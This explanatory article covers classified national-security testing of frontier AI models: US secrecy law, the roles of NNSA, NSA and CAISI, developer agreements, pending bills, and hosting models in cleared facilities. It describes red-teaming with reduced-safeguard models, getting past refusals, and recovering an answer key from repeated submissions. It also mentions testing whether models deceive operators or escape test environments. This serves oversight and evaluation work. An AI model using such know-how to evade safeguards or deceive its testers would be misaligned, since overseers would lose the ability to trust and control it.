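# Classified evaluation of frontier AI by national laboratories and security agencies

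## Why some AI risks are tested in secret

In classified evaluations of frontier AI, governments test the most capable AI models under official secrecy. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the national laboratories that serve it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) do most of this testing. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, and the NSA is the country's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency. These organizations test whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack.

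Most AI testing is public, or could be. Anybody can check the answers to a mathematics test, for example, but checking answers about weapon design can require secret knowledge. Suppose a tester asks a model about a difficult step in designing a nuclear weapon and gets a fluent, detailed reply. An outside physicist may be able to say that the reply sounds plausible, but judging whether it is right takes someone who knows the right answer, and most people who know it learned it inside a weapons programme. To grade many replies consistently, that person also has to write the answer down. That written answer is then secret, and so is anything else from which a reader could work it out.

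A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. New models regularly replace older ones in this group, so a finding about last year's frontier model may not hold for this year's. An evaluation is a structured test consisting of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a rule for scoring its output. In a classified evaluation, the questions, reference answers, results or setting are officially secret.

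Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person to do harm, compared with the tools that person already has. A model that recites an encyclopaedia entry on fission gives none, because the person could already read the entry. A correct answer is therefore not enough to show uplift. The tester also has to judge how hard the answer would have been to get another way. For weapons, that judgement may itself depend on secret knowledge of which steps people find difficult.

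A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model cannot meaningfully help someone build a bomb, and cite test results as evidence. If those results are secret, the people who have to accept or reject the argument may not be allowed to read them.

### Two systems of secrecy

The United States classifies information under two separate legal systems. The larger rests on presidential orders rather than laws passed by Congress. Nuclear weapons information is the most notable exception, as Lauren Harper pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026).

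President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions that must hold before anyone may classify a piece of information:

- The person classifying it must have the authority to do so.
- The government must own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it.
- It must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
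- The classifier must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The classification level depends on how severe that damage would be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Information classified this way is called national security information. The order is still in force. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises classification, named it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of these rules.

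The order leaves nuclear secrets to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act's category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. Unlike information covered by the order, Restricted Data is classified without anyone having to mark it first, and lawyers call it "born secret".

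Restricted Data is a smaller category in practice than it sounds. Under the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the Director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. The Code's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists seven criteria for that ruling, including whether the information would help terrorists and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. If significant doubt remains, the Director cannot classify the information. Basic science and civilian power reactors are presumed unclassified, but uranium enrichment technology is not, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to license some civilian plants on partly secret evidence.

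| | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| Whose information | The government's, or information under its control | Anyone's |
| When secrecy begins | When an authorised official decides | When the information comes into existence |
| When secrecy ends | On a set date or event, normally within 25 years | Only when officials decide to declassify |

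Under the Atomic Energy Act, a finding about nuclear weapon design may be secret before anyone in government has heard of it. Biology, chemistry and software have no equivalent law. If a company discovers, with its own staff and its own model, that the model can help design a dangerous pathogen, the finding is not automatically national security information, because the government neither owns nor controls it. If the company had done the same work for the government, officials could classify it.

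Most classification involves no new decision. A person who restates classified material in a new form, for instance as the reference answer to a test question, has to carry over the old marking, which officials call derivative classification. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, and she argues that a good deal of this secrecy is unnecessary. Both systems forbid officials to classify something to hide an error or spare an agency or a company embarrassment, which ought to stop them from classifying a test score because it is embarrassing. But a wrong decision can be hard to get reversed. The government's top declassification appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO, over half of them there because an agency had missed its own deadline.

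### Who may see a secret, and where

Under Obama's order, a person may read classified information only if they have been officially found eligible (the clearance), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, called Q and L. A Q clearance can give access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, but it also covers national security information up to Secret. In practice, a tester working on weapon design needs a Q clearance.

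Access to classified information depends on a need to know as well as a clearance. Officials have to determine that the person requires the specific information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A clearance alone does not entitle a chemist to see the answer key for a nuclear evaluation. If a cleared employee of an AI company wanted to know why the company's model did badly, an official would have to decide that telling them serves some government purpose.

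The rules also forbid taking classified information off official premises without authorisation, and they require computers that process it to keep unauthorised people out. A building or computer system approved to hold such information is called a cleared facility. Once a tester types a classified question into a model, the computer running that model is handling classified information. Testers therefore have to either use the model in a cleared facility or leave out their most revealing questions.

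Controlled unclassified information is a category below the classified levels that agencies may share only under set rules. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance. A developer's confidential technical details might fall into this category, so the public might be unable to read even the unclassified part of a test report.

### Secrets that begin outside the government

In 1979 the federal government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put it together from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the article set out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", as Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?*. Judge Robert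 Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension.

No higher court ruled on Warren's order. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article later that year. So the best-known precedent on privately created Restricted Data is a trial judge's preliminary order, which binds no other court.

A language model does something close to what Morland did. It takes in an enormous amount of public text and puts pieces of it together on request. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model whose output contains instructions for a nuclear weapon "may well be communicating restricted data", even if every ingredient came from public sources. They add that if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights might be born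 secret too. If the model stays on the developer's servers behind a filter, perhaps only its outputs would be.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that there is much secret information to draw out of a model. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter to stop Anthropic's model Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is moot if Claude never had access to them. This is a strong argument against the worry that a model will recite secret documents, but a weaker one against the worry that it will work out the same information by reasoning. Morland had no clearance, and neither did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and whose work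 the government then classified, according to Zhang and Henderson. Whether a particular model can do the same is an empirical question that people without access to the secrets are badly placed to settle.

The law is less clear about automatic secrecy than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, cannot delegate the decision, and must announce it in the Federal Register without giving details. A company whose model produces something alarming may therefore hold information that fits the statutory definition but that no official has ruled on.

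The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson think a court could find "reason to believe" in a developer's own public warnings, and cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it was substantially closer to such risks than a year before. If they are right, the law creates a bad incentive, because a company that looks for the danger and reports it honestly would have a weaker defence than one that never looked.

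Finally, the First Amendment limits what the government can suppress. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) agree that Restricted Data need not be government data, but they expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Such bans are presumed unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a language model's output is protected speech. It is unclear how courts would decide a modern *Progressive* case about a model, and a developer would presumably rather have the government examine its model quietly than become the test case.

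### Harmless facts and dangerous confirmations

The government's argument against Morland was about combining information, and the executive-order system has an explicit rule for that. Under Obama's order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. For example, a guard rota, a floor plan and a delivery timetable might each be harmless, but together they could show when a particular door is unwatched.

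Test designers soon find that a test may need protection even when none of its individual questions does. A hundred questions drawn from open textbooks could together show which steps the weapons laboratories think are hard and which they think are not worth asking about. A table of the topics on which models fail could show the same.

Confirming information that is already public can disclose a secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* has a "no comment" rule: people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that they see in the open literature. The rule applies even to material that has been on the internet for years, because a leak does not automatically declassify information. Suppose ten accounts of a design feature are in circulation and nine are wrong. Readers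 cannot tell which one is right, so an official who confirms the correct account discloses the secret.

Grading a model's answer can reveal sensitive information. If anyone can get the answer from the model, a cleared expert who publicly marks it "correct" tells everyone which account to believe. Marking it "incorrect" also gives something away, though usually less.

Even if testers report only a total score, outsiders who can resubmit answers can work out the answer key. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone could submit a full set of answers, then change the first answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right; if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, both were wrong, and trying a third option shows whether that one or the fourth is right. Each question needs at most two changes, so 201 submissions are enough to recover every answer.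 Testers can guard against this by limiting the number of runs or reporting scores only in broad bands, but both make the result less useful to the developer.

### What exactly is secret in a test

Governments can and do apply different levels of secrecy to a test's questions, its answer key, its score and the fact that it took place, so it helps to consider each separately.

Test questions are sensitive when they reveal what the government knows or fears. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* of October 2024 directed the Energy Department to seek to build infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risk, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified information about threats. *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reported that President Trump's order of June 2026 created classified benchmarks for advanced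 models. Testers also have a technical reason to hide questions, since public questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on them.

The answer key can be secret even when the questions are not. The question "Would this design work?" reveals nothing, but the answer might be among the most sensitive facts a government holds. This is the hardest of the four to open up, because outsiders can't check the grading without seeing the answers.

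A test score is often less sensitive than the answer key, but it can still help an adversary choose which model to use or steal for a given purpose. The score is also the part that developers and regulators most need. Agencies can sometimes meet part of that need with a sanitised summary, a version of the finding rewritten for people without clearance.

The existence of a secret test may be entirely public. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that NNSA specialists had been testing its model Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) named the agency and the model, and reported Anthropic's belief that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. These disclosures did not require publishing any test questions. But if the existence of a record is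 itself classified, Obama's order lets an agency answer a freedom of information request by refusing to confirm or deny that it has one. An outsider who gets that reply cannot tell whether a model failed a secret test or was never tested.

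## Who does the testing and under what authority

No American law requires a developer to let the government test its model. The agencies that run the tests rely on presidential instructions, general powers that Congress gave them long before language models existed, and agreements with the companies. Presidents have rewritten their instructions several times since 2023, so the agency responsible for a given risk depends on the date.

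### Biden's division of the work

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) was the first serious attempt to organise this testing. Its strongest provision required any company training a model above a set amount of computing power to tell the Commerce Department and report the results of its own safety tests, but not to hand over the model. This provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president some power over private industry for national defence. The order also told the Energy Department to develop ways of testing whether AI could add to nuclear, chemical or biological threats, but left much of the national security detail to a later memorandum.

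A few months before that memorandum appeared, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warned that an AI emergency could spill across department boundaries, and urged the government to settle which agency would handle what. In October 2024 Biden (2024), in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, settled much of it, at least for testing:

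- The AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for the risk of models acting on their own.
- The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.
- The NSA, through its AI Security Center, would run classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks.
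- Nobody got the lead on classified chemical and biological tests. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to agree on a roadmap, and Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable facilities.

Biden excluded the civilian institute from testing for nuclear risk, even when the tests were unclassified. That makes sense because an unclassified nuclear question can easily have a secret answer. In the other fields, the institute was supposed to have the central role. Agencies had to send it their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and it was the government's main channel for telling a developer that its model was dangerous.

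These orders applied to agencies and did not bind any company. Biden described both the classified and the unclassified tests as voluntary. The Energy Department had to complete its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA having the model at the right classification level, so no deadline applied if a company never supplied its model.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

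President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. Three days later, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), he told officials to end all the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models.

Trump left the 2024 memorandum in place for more than a year, though. Its deadlines for building and first using the new tests all fell between February and July 2025, so it was up to his officials to meet them. The day after Biden signed the memorandum, the Energy Department had announced in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that it would lead nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government. The department's later overview, *AI*, repeated the claim in nearly the same words.

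In early June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The public text of the new memorandum assigns no one to test commercial frontier models for nuclear risk. Most of its testing provisions concern whether AI that the government itself will use is reliable, secure and controllable enough for soldiers and intelligence officers. For example, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods. Trump also told several agencies, including the Energy Department and the NSA, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies".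 These may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the stated aim is to protect American AI from theft and copying.

The NNSA can probably still test models, because the Energy Department has its own responsibilities for nuclear weapons and nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act, and companies can still offer it models. But the department no longer has a published deadline for testing a model it receives, or a published duty to send the president an annual assessment or share its results with the Commerce Department. Trump ordered a classified annex, due by early September 2026, which may have restored some of these duties, though people without clearance cannot find out whether it did.

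Cyber testing, however, gained a firmer basis on June 2, a few days before the memorandum, when Trump issued Executive Order 14409. The order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and created a voluntary process for developers to submit them for review before release.

### The Commerce Department's centre and the TRAINS taskforce

The AI Safety Institute has kept its testing role under new names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explained in May 2026 that Lutnick had also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The center therefore already had a separate instruction when Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum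 a month later. The public record shows no such instruction for the NNSA.

The centre is small compared with the agencies that hold the secrets, and it borrows their experts through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on November 20, 2024, with the institute in the chair. The first members were:

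- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST gave that number without naming the newcomers.

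CAISI deals with the developer and obtains the model. Evaluators from other agencies may then join the test, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Between tests, taskforce members work together to develop new benchmarks and evaluation methods, assess risks, and run red-teaming exercises. This helps make up for a shortage of people who understand both weapons science and AI. A weapons scientist may know exactly which step in a process defeats most people but not how to get a language model to do its best work on that step, while an AI specialist at CAISI is likely to know how to get the model's best work but not which step to test.

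NIST presented the taskforce in 2024 as a way to implement Biden's memorandum. It is unclear how the loss of that memorandum affects the taskforce. Agencies can lend each other experts without a presidential order, but they can also stop more easily without one.

### The agreements with developers

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for joint research and for government evaluation of models before and after public release. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, whereas the centre's mandate under Biden had been for unclassified tests. NIST added that developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

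OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024. NIST reported that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). With the three new agreements, CAISI had arrangements with five of the leading American developers.

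CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, though the public has seen far fewer. The total mixes tests done before and after release. NIST did not say how many were classified, how many different models they covered, or how long each one took, so a single evaluation could be anything from an afternoon of questions to a two-month investigation. The total is decent evidence that the centre had become a working test operation, but it is hard to judge from it how thoroughly anyone had tested a particular model.

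These agreements are voluntary. NIST did not say whether a company that has signed one can withhold a particular model from testing, or what would happen if it did. It described the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a company that gets a bad result seems free to decide how to respond.

A company that sells to the government could still lose business by refusing testing. Under Trump's memorandum, national security agencies must test the AI they adopt, so a supplier can hardly refuse those tests. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In early 2026, Klare recounts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it insisted on limits to the military use of Claude. That dispute was about the use of AI in war and surveillance, not safety testing, but it might make other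 companies more reluctant to refuse a request from an agency that is also a customer.

| Arrangement | Legal footing | Status in December 2026 | May a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of developers' own test results | 2023 order, using the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 | No, while it lasted |
| NNSA nuclear and radiological tests | 2024 memorandum until June 2026; since then the Energy Department's general powers | No public mandate | Yes |
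| CAISI evaluations | Agreements with individual companies | Continuing under CAISSI | Yes |
| NSA review of covered frontier models | Executive Order 14409 | In force | Yes |
| Energy Department evaluation programme | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not law | No, if enacted |

### Bills to make testing compulsory

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would no longer let developers refuse testing of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified testing. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights if the Secretary of Energy asked. Nobody could release a covered system, even as open source, without complying, and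 the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The bill would require a developer to participate in testing and supply what the Energy Secretary requests, but the developer could then release the model however badly the tests went. The Energy Department would give the developer a formal report and could recommend ways of containing the risks, but could not forbid the release. The sponsors' stated purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

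There is a good case for putting the Energy Department in charge of the testing, because it already has cleared staff, cleared computers and the legal authority to handle Restricted Data. But the testing required by the bill would take much more than weapons expertise. Testers would have to estimate the chance of a long list of incidents, including loss of control, use of the system as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, deception of its operators, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties and healthy labour markets. A nuclear weapons laboratory probably has little expertise in labour markets.

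The computing threshold is another weak point because computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, and a new generation of models could easily arrive before then. The NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 is more sensible because it is based on what a model can do, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

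The bill has not moved. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed the latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. That September, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported their letter and said that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November elections.

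Other senators were negotiating a broader bipartisan bill. They were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). They also wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models, which goes further than Hawley and Blumenthal do, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who were leading them, said that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner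 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October 2026 that would require "continuous" testing of frontier models by the government and third parties, against standards written by NIST. One of the committee's Democratic aides suggested in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that national security experts might test whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons, and outside testers whether models deceive their operators or escape their test environments. That seems to suit the available expertise better than giving the Energy Department all the testing. However, the framework has no legislative text yet, and its penalties are undecided. Earlier in the year, Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young co-sponsored a more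 modest bill, S. 3952, which would write NIST's AI centre into law but keep its testing standards voluntary.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. They may have an easier time in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* also quoted Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing.

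### Britain's institute and what allies can share

Britain gave the central role to the AI Security Institute, a civilian body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

The British institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Some of its staff hold security clearances. It still publishes a good deal. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart released joint reports on tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests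 of more than 30 models and found that models could complete about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The American centre has since stopped publishing.

The British institute works with intelligence agencies and still tells the public something useful, but its example doesn't show that everything could be public. Its published tests mostly cover cyber, chemistry, biology and the ability of models to act on their own, not nuclear weapon design, where publishing is hardest. Readers also can't tell how much the institute withholds.

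How much the two governments can share about a finding depends on its legal category. Unclassified results are the easiest to share. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information and run joint tests, although a developer may object if one government gives the other the developer's confidential technical details.

American officials must follow their government's disclosure policy when they share national security information with Britain, and a 1961 security agreement requires each country to protect the other's secrets and not pass them on without permission. Cyber findings have the most established route, because the NSA and GCHQ have shared signals intelligence under the UKUSA agreement since 1946. The NSA could send GCHQ a classified result about a model, but GCHQ might need American permission before showing it to anyone outside the group the NSA had approved.

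The Atomic Energy Act allows the United States to share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement, and the conditions are especially strict for weapon design. Britain has such an agreement, the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, which the two governments made permanent in 2024. They wrote it for their weapons programmes, so the natural recipients are the Ministry of Defence and its Atomic Weapons Establishment. An NNSA finding that a model had worked out part of a weapon design could perhaps reach British weapons scientists under the agreement without reaching the AI Security Institute.

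Biden's memorandum required defence and intelligence agencies, when revising their policies, to consider the barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies. That requirement ended with the rest of the memorandum in June 2026. Trump's replacement does provide for sharing findings with allies, but those findings concern threats from foreign AI.

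## How a model is brought into a cleared facility

The best-documented case of a frontier model entering a classified system is the NNSA's testing of Claude, but the public record of it has large gaps. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic later wrote that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming its models "in a secure environment" before they began building safeguards together. The table lists what is public about each step, and what probably happened where nothing has been published.

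| Step | On the public record | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A partnership from April 2024 | Terms on logs, theft and publication |
| Model version | Claude 3 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether Anthropic reduced the safeguards |
| Hosting | AWS helped; Anthropic described a top secret environment | Probably the cloud that Amazon runs for Top Secret government work |
| System approval | Nothing | An official accepted the security risks in writing |
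| Test sessions | NNSA staff red-teamed the models for a year | Tools, number of questions, way of grading |
| Classification review | The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share | Reviewers checked the list, and perhaps transcripts, for secrets |
| Return or deletion | Nothing | AWS or the NNSA deleted old copies in place |

It is also unclear how much weapons information the testers could type in. Approval to hold Top Secret information does not automatically cover Restricted Data. In June 2026 the NNSA launched a cloud, built with AWS, for Restricted Data at the Secret level and called it the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data (NNSA, 2026). The Claude tests had begun more than two years earlier, so either the NNSA had given some smaller system a narrower approval, or the testers kept Restricted Data out of their prompts.

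### The agreement

The company and the agency first have to settle what "access" means. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that this could mean using a service the company controls, installing a copy in a government system, or getting access only for security testing. Parts of the NSA had temporarily lost Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between the company and the administration, so an agency that relies on a company's service can lose a model halfway through a test for unrelated reasons.

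Most terms of the agreements between developers and the government are secret. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A workable agreement presumably covers who keeps logs, who pays for the computing, who is responsible for a leak of the weights, and what each side may publish.

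Testers can skip all this for an open-weight model. As *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes, they can download the weights and run the test on machines they control.

### Why testers ask for reduced-safeguard models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and usually add filters to block dangerous answers the model still gives. If a tester asks a weapons question and the model refuses, the tester learns that the refusal works for that wording, but not what the model knows. Someone else may find a wording that gets an answer, and anyone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing. So testers ask for a version with reduced safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only".

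Evaluators also need the ordinary version, because how much a model can do and how well its safeguards hold are separate questions. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year, lists both versions among its requests, along with a way to switch safeguards on and off and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen task).

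Without a reduced-safeguard model, testers spend much of a short testing window getting past refusals before they can measure anything. A low score is then hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may be refusing to help. In a classified test, testers who can't get past the refusals also can't post the secret question online to ask for ideas.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows what deep access looks like, though for unclassified work. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards and its internal policy guidance. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Real attackers would have none of these advantages,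 as OpenAI says, so the reports are better evidence of where the safeguards could fail than of how easily an attacker would get past them.

A model with reduced safeguards is also more dangerous if stolen. UK AISI warns that evaluators may themselves produce systems that are riskier than the originals and need stronger protection. The version they test may differ from the one released to the public. To gain time, UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it says that how similar the two must be is an open question.

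### Three places to run the model

The choice of host determines most of the later arrangements. No agency has published a full description of its set-up, so several entries in this table, especially those on insiders and tools, are inferences from how such systems normally work.

| | Company's own servers | Government-approved cloud | Laboratory's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts? | The testers and, in principle, the company | The testers and cleared administrators at the agency or cloud provider | The testers and the laboratory's cleared administrators |
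| Who could steal the weights? | Company insiders, or hackers who break into the company | The same people, plus insiders at the cloud provider or agency | The same people as at the company, plus laboratory insiders or anyone who intercepts the delivery |
| What tools can the model use? | The widest choice, including web search and the company's own agent software | Software that officials have approved, normally without the open internet | Whatever the laboratory can install and get approved, normally without the open internet |
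| Can testers ask classified questions? | No, unless the servers are themselves approved | Yes, up to the approved level | Yes, up to the approved level |

Querying the company's servers is by far the easiest arrangement. The testers get the newest model the day it is ready, and the company's engineers can fix problems as they come up. But the prompts arrive on the company's servers in plain text. Companies can promise to keep no logs, and Trask and colleagues accept that such promises have long kept test prompts confidential, but the testers have to trust the company to keep its word.

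Hosting a model in a government-approved cloud lets evaluators use classified prompts, but it requires a second copy of the weights. The company still has its original, so the second copy can only add to the risk of theft, by an amount that depends on the host. Weights on a network with no internet connection are hard to steal from abroad, and the main risk there is probably an insider with a security clearance.

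A company has the least control over its model when the weights are on a laboratory's own machines. OpenAI has accepted this for research use, and its o3 model runs on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. If the agreement allows it, testers who hold the weights can do things that are impossible through an ordinary service, such as reading the model's internal activity as it answers or checking how likely it was to give a different reply.

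An agent is a model with software that lets it browse, run code and work through a task over many steps, and this software can greatly change what the model achieves. If testers run a bare model on an isolated network, while an attacker runs the same model with web search and good agent software, the classified test will understate the danger. Testers can reproduce some of these tools inside the facility, for instance by loading a large store of web pages, but officials must approve each addition.

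### Approving the computer system

Before a federal agency uses a computer system, a senior official has to accept its security risks in writing, a decision called an authority to operate. According to the Federal News Network commentary *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), an AI service goes through much the same process as a database or a web application, with network isolation, security controls and continuous monitoring. Controlling access to documents is harder. If testers connect the model to a searchable store of files at several classification levels, and the search software doesn't check each user's permissions, the model can give a tester secrets that the tester has no need to know.

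Approval can take longer than a model stays current. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months after the NNSA began testing its predecessor, so if approval had taken six months, the tests would have covered an outdated model. Approval for unclassified government systems, which is probably faster than for classified ones, has sped up considerably. It took well over a year for OpenAI's GPT-4, but GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 and reached federal customers in August, as Defense One reported.

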